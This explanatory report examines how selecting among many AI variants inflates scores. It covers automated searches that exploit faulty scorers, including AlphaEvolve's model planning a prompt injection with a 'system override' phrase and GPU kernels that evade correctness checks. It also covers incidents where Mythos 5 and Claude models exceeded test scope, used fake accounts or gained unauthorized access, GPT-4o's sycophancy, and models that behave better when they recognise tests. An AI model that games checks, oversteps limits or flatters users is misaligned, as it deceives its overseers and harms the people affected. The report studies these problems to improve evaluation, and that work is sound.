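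Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of one partly trained model and gave each different data for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. This was at most 1% of the data the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. After identical further training, using either of two methods, they ended up far apart. The copies differed only in that last portion of pretraining data, so it must have caused the later differences, which none of the benchmarks had detected.

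Scores during pretraining have similar limits. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens with a later one at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. Further pretraining had improved results on tasks like those in the training data, but not on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had chosen the earlier checkpoint using a set of small tests of generalization, so some measurements taken before the final training did help identify the better checkpoint. This is a single comparison, and another run might give a different result.

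*No Second Run* (2026), which compared 23 checkpoints before and after fine-tuning, also concludes that scores before fine-tuning do not fully capture a checkpoint's potential. It proposes measuring how fast a model learns. For most models, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. Suppose one model starts at 40% and gains two points each time the data doubles, while another starts at 36% and gains three. The second model catches up after four doublings, or 16 times the data. The paper tests this measure on different models, but not as a way to choose among checkpoints of one run.

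*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that two measures predict the result of reinforcement learning better than the model's score after fine-tuning does, according to *TailSFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods. One is the model's prediction error on held-out examples, and the other is how often it solves a problem at least once in many attempts.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports more encouraging results for three base models, which have had only pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, they solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and three tests designed for base models had put them in the same order. But a test that ranked at random would order three models correctly one time in six, and these models were very different, so ordering them was much easier than choosing between neighboring checkpoints of one run.

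In practice, the choice can depend on a very small test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two models that the developers shipped because each had the top score in its training run on a quick test of 19 cases, where one case is worth more than five percentage points. In each run, several consecutive checkpoints passed at least 18 cases. The chosen checkpoint therefore probably came from a good stretch of training, but 19 cases were hardly enough to tell which checkpoint in that stretch was best.

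### The best of *n* answers

A developer can also select among single answers. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the classic experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

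To compare different values of *n*, they measured how far selection shifts the model's output from its ordinary answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*:

divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula follows from the winner's rank. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, *u* is equally likely to take any value between zero and one. For the best of *n* answers, *u* has density *n* *u*^(*n*−1). The divergence is the average of ln(*n* *u*^(*n*−1)) over winning answers, which equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. That average is −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

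With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The last column below uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape.

| Answers, *n* | Divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
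| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the gold score starts to fall at about 150 answers, but it would take about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then checked it with up to 60,000 answers. The form still fit, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

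Normal errors that are independent of quality could not produce this downturn, as shown in the mathematics section. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because strong selection finds unusual answers that the proxy was not trained to score.

The point where the gold score started to fall depended mostly on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers reduced the benefit of selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A developer who replaces the answering model but keeps the old reward model therefore probably can't select much harder before the gold score falls.

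More data improves the proxy only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It increases the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and finds that the reward gain grows in line with √(log *M*), both for best-of-*n* and for other ways of optimizing. If that pattern continued, *M* would have to reach about 1.2 billion to produce the same improvement again.

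These experiments probably understate the problem with real reward models. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture any gap between the labels and what people want. A proxy trained on human judgements has that error in addition to its own error in predicting the labels.

### Which experiments measure luck and which measure flaws

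The prompt and program experiments score the winner again with the same metric on different data, so they mostly measure how much of its original score was due to luck in selection. The checkpoint and best-of-*n* experiments mostly measure flaws in the metric, because their second measure is closer to what the developer wants.

| Variants | Selected by | Measured again by | Main cause of the gap |
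|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Score on one set of questions | Score on other questions | Luck |
| Agents' programs | Validation score | Contest test score | Luck, with some scoring faults |
| Checkpoints | Score before further training | Score after further training | Flaw |
| Answers | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Flaw |

A single experiment could measure both luck and the judge's flaw. Researchers could choose a prompt with a cheap AI judge, then have the judge and careful human experts mark the answers that prompt produces on new questions. The drop in the judge's marks from the questions used for choosing to the new ones would measure luck. To measure the flaw, the judge and experts would also mark an unselected prompt's answers to the new questions, and the researchers would check how much of the chosen prompt's remaining lead the experts confirmed.

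## Automated searches that exploited faults in their scoring

Most scoring programs have faults that nobody has noticed, and a search that tries thousands of candidates may produce one that triggers such a fault. If the fault raises the candidate's score, the search keeps that candidate and often generates later ones from it.

Researchers who evolve computer programs met this problem before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects their anecdotes. It describes GenProg, a system that repaired faulty software by making random edits and keeping the versions that passed the most tests. For a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so an empty list passed. For another program, the tests compared the output with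 a file of correct answers, and the selected version deleted the file.

GenProg edited programs at random, so selection alone must have led it to delete the answer file, even though a programmer who did the same would look like a cheat. This reasoning doesn't hold when a language model writes the candidates, because a model that can read the scoring code might exploit the fault deliberately.

### Sakana AI's GPU programs

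In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. The system generated many versions of each kernel, rejected those with wrong output, and built new versions from the fastest. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

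Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that outside users then examined the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such an exploit can work on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The test runs a correct kernel just before the candidate, so the candidate can reuse the correct kernel's results. This could even happen by accident. A candidate that reserves memory for its answer but never writes one may receive the block that the correct kernel has just released, which still contains the right answer. It would then pass the check very quickly without doing any work.

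Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of such faults. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a successor system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable faults. Some kernels that exploited faults had shown speedups of 50 to 120 times. These figures don't show how far the original February results would have fallen. The drop may also partly reflect the changed mix of tasks, because some flawed KernelBench tasks had slow reference programs that a legitimate kernel could easily beat.

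The researchers also built a stricter benchmark, which checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. The best kernels on this benchmark ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard ones. But the search still chose kernels by their speed on a single input size, and on two simple tasks the speedups were smaller at other sizes.

The speedups don't show whether the models exploited the faults on purpose. Failing to write to a block of memory is an ordinary bug, and a search that selects for speed would keep it. A kernel that searched through memory for the correct answer would be much harder to explain as an accident.

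### AlphaEvolve's impossible scores

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores the results, and makes further programs from the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of the system on 67 mathematical problems and describes several scoring faults that it exploited.

One problem was to find how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made of arches that bulge upward. Each AlphaEvolve program had to produce 100 networks, written as lists of numbers. The scorer plotted each network's link density and triangle density, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

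The scoring joined points on an arch with straight lines, which pass below the arch, through combinations that no network can have. The winning programs placed their points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, and the programs then converged on the correct curve.

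Intent is unlikely here. The researchers asked the model for lists of numbers without telling it what problem the numbers represented, so it could not have identified the low area as impossible unless it inferred the problem.

For another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first scorer accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many points in almost the same place, which made their distances indistinguishable. The scorer in the paper divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the points together makes the score worse. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant corners for each corner, but none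 with four. Nobody knew whether a polygon with four exists, so researchers could not have detected the fault by noticing an impossible score.

#### A model that described its exploit

The best evidence of intent comes from a logic puzzle in which a program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards before opening a door. The best door hid $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third was truthful only about a particular door. Cheap language models played the guards.

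AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have earned $110 every time, but they averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the convoluted wording. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's model then proposed a "prompt injection" (text that makes another model ignore its instructions) and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". A later program, which told the guard that a system override required it to tell the truth, averaged the full $110.

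The model described the fault and a plan to exploit it before writing the programs that did so, which is strong evidence that it meant to exploit the fault. This is not evidence that it tried to deceive the researchers, since they could read the plan. Its perfect score also provides little evidence about the puzzle, because a guard who followed the rules would not obey the override.

In a related game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by querying a cheap model that had access to it. The best programs worded their queries so that the model's reply revealed the function. The researchers then restricted the replies to yes or no. Programs that could query the model still beat those that could not, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

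### Two cases from 2026

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that falls at each step of a procedure for smoothing the sharp points of a geometric shape. In the first few runs, the programs received information that changed over time, such as how many pieces the procedure had added so far. A program can make its output fall at every step by counting down as that number rises, whatever happens to the shape. In the design the paper describes, the programs receive only a fixed list of the sharp point's own properties, and the scorer stays the same throughout the search. According to the paper, some apparently perfect scores also came from weak tests or defects in the scoring.

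*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an automated trading research system that used one period of market data for discovery, another for validation, and a final period that it could open only once. One of 228 variants, a bet that the S&P 500 would rise overnight, passed every validation check with a weekly Sharpe ratio of 2.27. Zhang then compared the profit on each trade with the movement of the index. The index's rise accounted for 56% of the payoff, and the rest was not reliably above zero. Zhang rejected the strategy and required the same comparison for later strategies of this kind.

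A simpler check exposed a similar fault among 232 rules for trading funds. The four rules that passed the discovery stage each bought either after a 20-day fall in prices or after a 20-day rise. If opposite signals both appear to work, the signal is probably irrelevant, and these rules had profited from holding funds while the market was rising. Three of the four went on to validation and failed every performance check. The variants came from grids of settings, so no model was involved that could have aimed at the fault.

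### Evidence that a model aimed at the fault

Language models write bugs by accident, and a search will keep any bug that raises the score. To find out whether a model exploited a scoring fault on purpose, researchers would have to look at how the exploit arose or change the information the model is given.

| Test | If the model hit the fault by accident | If the model aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
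| Let the model read the scoring code in only half of the searches | New exploits are about equally common in both halves | New exploits are more common where the model can read the code |
| Move the fault to another part of the visible scoring code | Exploits of the new fault appear only after many attempts | Exploits of the new fault appear quickly |
| Read the model's notes from before the exploit first received a score | The notes do not mention the fault | The notes describe the fault and a plan to use it |
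| Examine all candidates, including discarded ones | The exploit appears among many similar bugs that gain nothing | Unusual code appears mainly where it raises the score |

Researchers should count how often the exploit arises independently, because a successful search may copy one accident into hundreds of later programs. They should give less weight to notes the model wrote after the high score, which may only explain what already worked. Notes that do not mention the fault are weak evidence that the exploit was unintentional, because they may omit things that influenced the model's code.

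Hiding the scoring code does not rule out intent either, since a model might work out the fault from the scores. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the scores that agents can see with their results on hidden tasks, across thousands of runs by three models. That comparison can show that an agent improved its score without improving at the real task, but cannot by itself show whether the agent meant to do so.

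### A luck threshold that the search can lower

A search can also exploit a correction for luck. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models search for trading strategies and applied the threshold of the deflated Sharpe ratio during the search instead of afterwards. After each trial, a program recalculates this threshold, which is the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone. It equals √*V* × *m*(*N*), where *N* is the number of trials so far and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. A strategy becomes the search's current choice only if it beats the previous best and exceeds the threshold. If the final choice is below the latest threshold when the search ends, the search reports "no certifiable discovery".

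More trials ought to raise the threshold, but an average strategy lowers it. Adding a score exactly equal to the mean leaves the sum of squared deviations unchanged, while the number that divides this sum goes up by one. The standard deviation, √*V*, therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2*N*). The other factor, *m*(*N*), grows roughly like √(2 ln *N*), so it rises by only about 1/(2*N* ln *N*). The combined relative change is

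−(1/(2*N*)) × (1 − 1/ln *N*)

At 50 trials, adding an exactly average score lowers the standard deviation by 1% and raises *m*(*N*) by about 0.3%, so the threshold falls by about 0.7%. Any new score within about 0.8 standard deviations of the mean also lowers the threshold. An honest search produces many such scores too, but its occasional extreme ones push the threshold back up. Padding the record with near copies of a mediocre strategy avoids those extremes.

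Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a floor on the variance, so that the program never uses a value of *V* below 0.12, a figure Gençay set in advance from eight earlier searches. The second is a high-water mark, which lets the threshold rise but never fall.

Suppose 30 strategies have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the best ratio is 0.75. The threshold is 0.83, the highest it has been so far, so the best strategy fails. The search then adds 30 strategies with exactly average Sharpe ratios.

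| Rule | Threshold after 60 trials | Does the strategy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | Yes |
| Variance floor of 0.12 | 0.81 | No |
| High-water mark | 0.83 | No |

Under the high-water mark, one extreme score early in the search can permanently raise the threshold, even if it came from a terrible strategy. There is therefore some reason to avoid unusual ideas once the search has produced a promising candidate. Zhang's system instead rejects near copies before they count as trials and accepts at most two candidates from any family of similar ideas.

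To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average strategies after the 30th trial. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 without a defence and 0.05 with the variance floor. It never fell with the high-water mark. After the insertion, a strategy passed in four of the 12 searches without a defence, and in one search with each defence. A script created the extra strategies, so the test proves that the fault exists but not that a language model would exploit it.

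Another experiment comes closer to testing intent because it varied what the model was shown. Gençay counted a strategy as a near copy if its returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier one. The median share of near copies was 69% when GPT-4.1 was shown a threshold that could fall, 64% when it was shown one that could not, and 65% when it was shown only the ordinary results. This pattern is what we would expect if the model were trying to lower the threshold, but there were only three searches in each condition. The difference between 69% and 65% also nearly disappeared when Gençay set the cutoff for a near copy at 0.90 or 0.99.

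### What the trading searches found

Gençay ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, most of them about 100 trials long, on 453 US stocks or 39 exchange-traded funds. In 36 of the 37 searches with a certification threshold, no strategy passed. The other 16 searches had no threshold and no option to report nothing, so all of them reported a strategy.

In every search, with or without a threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio in later years included zero. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58 in those years, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. These results give no reason to think that the threshold rejected a good strategy, but the experiment could easily have missed one. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would usually have looked no different from a worthless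 one. Gençay also did not add a strategy known to be good, so the experiment does not measure how often the threshold rejects good strategies.

The threshold is also more lenient than the 36 rejections make it appear. It equals the average maximum that luck alone would produce, and the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill would exceed it about 43% of the time. The rate here was much lower, probably in part because many candidates lost money after trading costs. The best of a losing group seldom gets far above zero, however many strategies the search tries.

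The candidates also resembled one another, so 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones by an eigenvalue-based measure, or 10 to 32 when calculated from their average correlation. Using seven instead of 100 in the formula would lower the threshold by about 45%. Gençay keeps the full count during the search because near copies would otherwise reduce both *V* and the number of trials, making the threshold even easier to lower.

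Gençay also tried stopping a search once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. The same rule always stopped the replayed searches before the 30 extra strategies could enter. Early stopping saves money when there is nothing to find, but it could end a search before a good strategy appears.

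#### The companion study

Gençay's August 2026 study, *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the correction after the search. GPT-4.1's best strategy in 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the luck threshold of 1.21. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95, so the study did not certify it. Over the next four years, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and earned 4.7%, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The later paper's rule requires only that a strategy exceed the threshold, so this strategy would probably have passed.

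The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because the winner still outranked the other candidates, most of which lost money. Zhang saw a similar collapse in an options-trading strategy that a language model had proposed. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation, but 0.26 in the final period.

In five shorter searches, the winning strategies all failed the August test and were rejected, but they later earned 26% to 33%. The market also rose over those years, so the profits are not clear evidence of skill.

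The August study also planted a strategy that cheated by using the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the selection period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. The later data could not expose this flaw in the metric because the simulation made future returns available there too. Gençay addressed the problem by letting the models build strategies only from approved inputs, which excluded future returns. Zhang found a less obvious version of the same fault. Of 138 ideas for betting on the price of bitcoin, the only one that formally passed used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

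## Selecting models by safety tests

Many safety tests count failures, such as the number of harmful requests a model helps with. If a developer compares several checkpoints and releases the one with the fewest failures, that model will usually look safer than it is.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that each help with 2% of harmful requests, and tests each one on 500 such requests. A typical checkpoint fails ten times, but the best of the 20 fails only about 4.7 times on average, which suggests a failure rate of 0.9%. If the developer allows at most five failures, a single checkpoint has a 6.5% chance of passing, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. These figures assume independent errors, so the effect would be smaller for real checkpoints.

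### When selection errs toward caution

Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, so a higher score indicates more danger. If 20 equally capable checkpoints each solve half of 100 hacking tasks on average, the highest score will be about 59. A developer who reports that score overstates the danger and may take unnecessary precautions. For example, if a score of 60 or higher triggers extra safeguards, a single checkpoint would trigger them 3% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would do so 44% of the time.

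The error is on the cautious side only if the developer reports the variants' highest hacking score. If the developer releases the variant with the lowest score and reports that score, luck again makes the model look safer than it is.

Even the highest score among several checkpoints can understate a model's abilities if the test is too easy. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Running the same tasks on more checkpoints would not have established one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

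### Rejecting models or training them to pass

Some AI safety researchers argue that using a test to reject models is much safer than training models to pass it. Their example concerns alignment, or whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

Suppose only 10% of the training methods a developer might try would produce an aligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But for any misaligned model that fails, some small change to its weights would produce a misaligned model that passes.

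If the developer rewards the model during training for passing the safety test, training will probably make that small change instead of the larger changes needed for alignment. The finished model passes, but the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%.

Now suppose the developer tests only finished models, discards any that fail, and starts again from scratch with another randomly chosen method. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The test remains informative because it did not influence how the developer trained the models.

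That 50% does not depend on how many models failed before one passed. The earlier finding that more trials mean more luck does not apply to it because the pass mark is fixed, whereas the score needed to come first among *N* variants rises with *N*. More attempts do, however, increase the chance of releasing a misaligned model. A developer who trains one model and gives up if it fails has a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned model, compared with 50% for a developer who continues until a model passes, which takes 5.6 attempts on average.

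#### Objections to the argument

The example may be too optimistic about both the training methods and the test. If only 1% of methods produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The methods may also succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no method works, so the chance of ending with an aligned model falls to 35%. Each failure is evidence that no method works. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, it has only a 19% chance of being aligned. An outsider who sees only the successful model could badly overestimate its safety.

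Real developers are also unlikely to start from scratch after every failure, and may instead adjust the failed model and test it again. Suppose each adjustment gives the model another chance to pass but never affects whether it is aligned. Every model then passes eventually, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%, just as if the developer had trained on the test. That chance would be higher if adjustments sometimes fixed the underlying problem.

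Training on a test can still be worthwhile if it makes alignment more likely. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but taught every model to pass, aligned or not. The test would no longer be informative, but the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model after one training run, instead of 50% after an average of 5.6 runs. The developer could also use the test on trial runs to learn which training methods work, then abandon the rest.

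### Misaligned models that always pass

In the original example, every misaligned model had the same 10% chance of passing. Suppose instead that five of the 90 misaligned models always pass, perhaps because the test has no questions about the kind of harm they would do. The other 85 each have a 4.7% chance of passing, so about four of them do. In total, nine misaligned models pass, as before, so a model that passes once still has a 50% chance of being aligned.

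The difference appears when the developer requires several passes, each on fresh questions of the same kind.

| Passes required | Chance of alignment if all errors are random | Chance of alignment if five misaligned models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 99% | 59% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 41% |

Requiring a second pass eliminates nearly all the misaligned models that passed the first time by luck, but none of the five that always pass. Requiring further passes raises the share of misaligned models among those that remain, because aligned models fail 10% of the time by chance and those five never fail. If the developer retested every model many times and released the one with the highest pass rate, it would choose one of those five misaligned models.

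Keeping every model that passes most of the time would be better. That would leave the ten aligned models and the five misaligned ones, so each remaining model would have a 67% chance of being aligned. Further retesting could not raise that chance, but a different kind of test could. If the new test caught 90% of misaligned models of every kind, including those five, a model that passed both tests once would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

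*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward would probably set that reward to the maximum and fail. A misaligned model that instead wants to influence how AI behaves after release might decline the offer and pass, because misbehaving could stop the developers from releasing it. Rejecting every model that fails would therefore tend to remove the reward-seekers and leave the influence-seekers.

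This argument is theoretical and does not establish how common either kind of model is. Redwood thinks developers could avoid overfitting to such tests without exceptional difficulty if they were not racing one another. But if training kept producing misaligned models, those models would keep failing a good test. Developers would then have to release a visibly misaligned model, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

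### Models that recognize a test

A model may also pass because it recognizes tests and behaves better during them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the model has learned to take extra care with prompts that resemble exam questions.

Suppose variant A misbehaves on 2% of tasks, both in tests and in ordinary use. Variant B misbehaves on 6% of tasks in ordinary use, but never when it recognizes a test, which it does 80% of the time. B therefore misbehaves on only 1.2% of test tasks, so the developer releases B, which misbehaves three times as often as A in ordinary use. A longer test of the same kind would only make the developer more likely to choose B.

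A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 11% to 35%.

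Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. An AI developer selecting models by these results would choose a newer one in either case, but it would be safer in ordinary use only if better training explained the results.

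Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would in ordinary work, so a test can overstate its danger. But a developer who picks the variant with the fewest failures will tend to get one that is more dangerous than its test results suggest.

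### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training produced this behavior and why the company's review did not stop the release.

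OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one updated model. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing changes one at a time can miss small harms that add up. Suppose a test can reliably detect only rises of two points or more in flattering answers, and each of ten changes causes a rise of half a point. Each change could pass, but together they would raise flattering answers by five points. OpenAI does not report figures like these, so this is only one way such a problem could arise.

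The release decision was a separate mistake. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did those of its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a weak check because they used some of the same feedback that training had begun to reward. If people give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, training on those ratings can make a model more sycophantic and improve its A/B results. OpenAI does not say how many users were in the test, but a larger test would mainly have confirmed that users liked the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the release, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had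 not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring those changes would require a different metric.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results were good. That should help, because the tests can reject a sycophantic model that users like. But if OpenAI uses the tests to choose among many candidates, faults in the tests will influence which model it releases.

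### What developers disclose about other candidates

OpenAI's account describes how it assembles a candidate model, but not how many candidates it considered for the April release. The training changes clearly involved many smaller comparisons, but OpenAI describes the final decision as whether to release a single update.

Reports from 2026 also mention unreleased versions. METR compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one of the four security incidents that Anthropic investigated involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. These references show that evaluators test intermediate versions, but not how many versions were considered for release or what part safety scores played in the choice.

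If training methods tend to succeed or fail together, a pass after many failures is much less reassuring than a pass on the first attempt. Readers therefore need to know how many candidates the developer tested and whether it adjusted models after they failed. They also need to know whether the published results came from the exact version it released, because results from an early checkpoint may no longer apply after further training.

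In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies and outside evaluators should publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Publishing more evidence would let other scientists form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. The test results of rejected candidates would be useful evidence to publish, although companies may want to keep some details of their training secret.

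#### Keeping the safety tests private

Outside evaluators can also keep their tests private. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study developers who deliberately train for whatever an evaluator measures. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society when it omits important tasks, such as those that test an unknown aspect of safety. If the evaluator instead chooses tasks at random and keeps them hidden, developers have a reason to improve more broadly.

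Repeated testing gradually reveals what the evaluator checks. Using fewer tasks in each round slows this down but makes the scores noisier. Scores based on ten tasks have about 2.2 times as much random error as scores based on 50. The extra noise helps a developer who submits many candidates and keeps the best, even if the developer doesn't intend to game the test. To prevent both problems, an evaluator could limit the number of candidates each developer may submit.

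### What a good safety result can rule out

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does not rely only on alignment tests. It gives four reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed:

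- Anthropic's experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular training processes it used for the current models
- the results of its alignment assessment

The report also acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This would weaken the alignment assessment, and it could also weaken the argument from earlier models if Anthropic judged those models by similar tests. The four reasons would then provide less assurance, because the same flaw would affect several of them.

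METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

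Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited does not depend on whether the developer picked a model that was good at passing alignment tests. But the argument becomes weaker as models improve, and it assumes that they are not hiding what they can do. It also relies on the capability tests being good enough, and in June METR's tasks failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities.

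#### Behavior too rare for the tests

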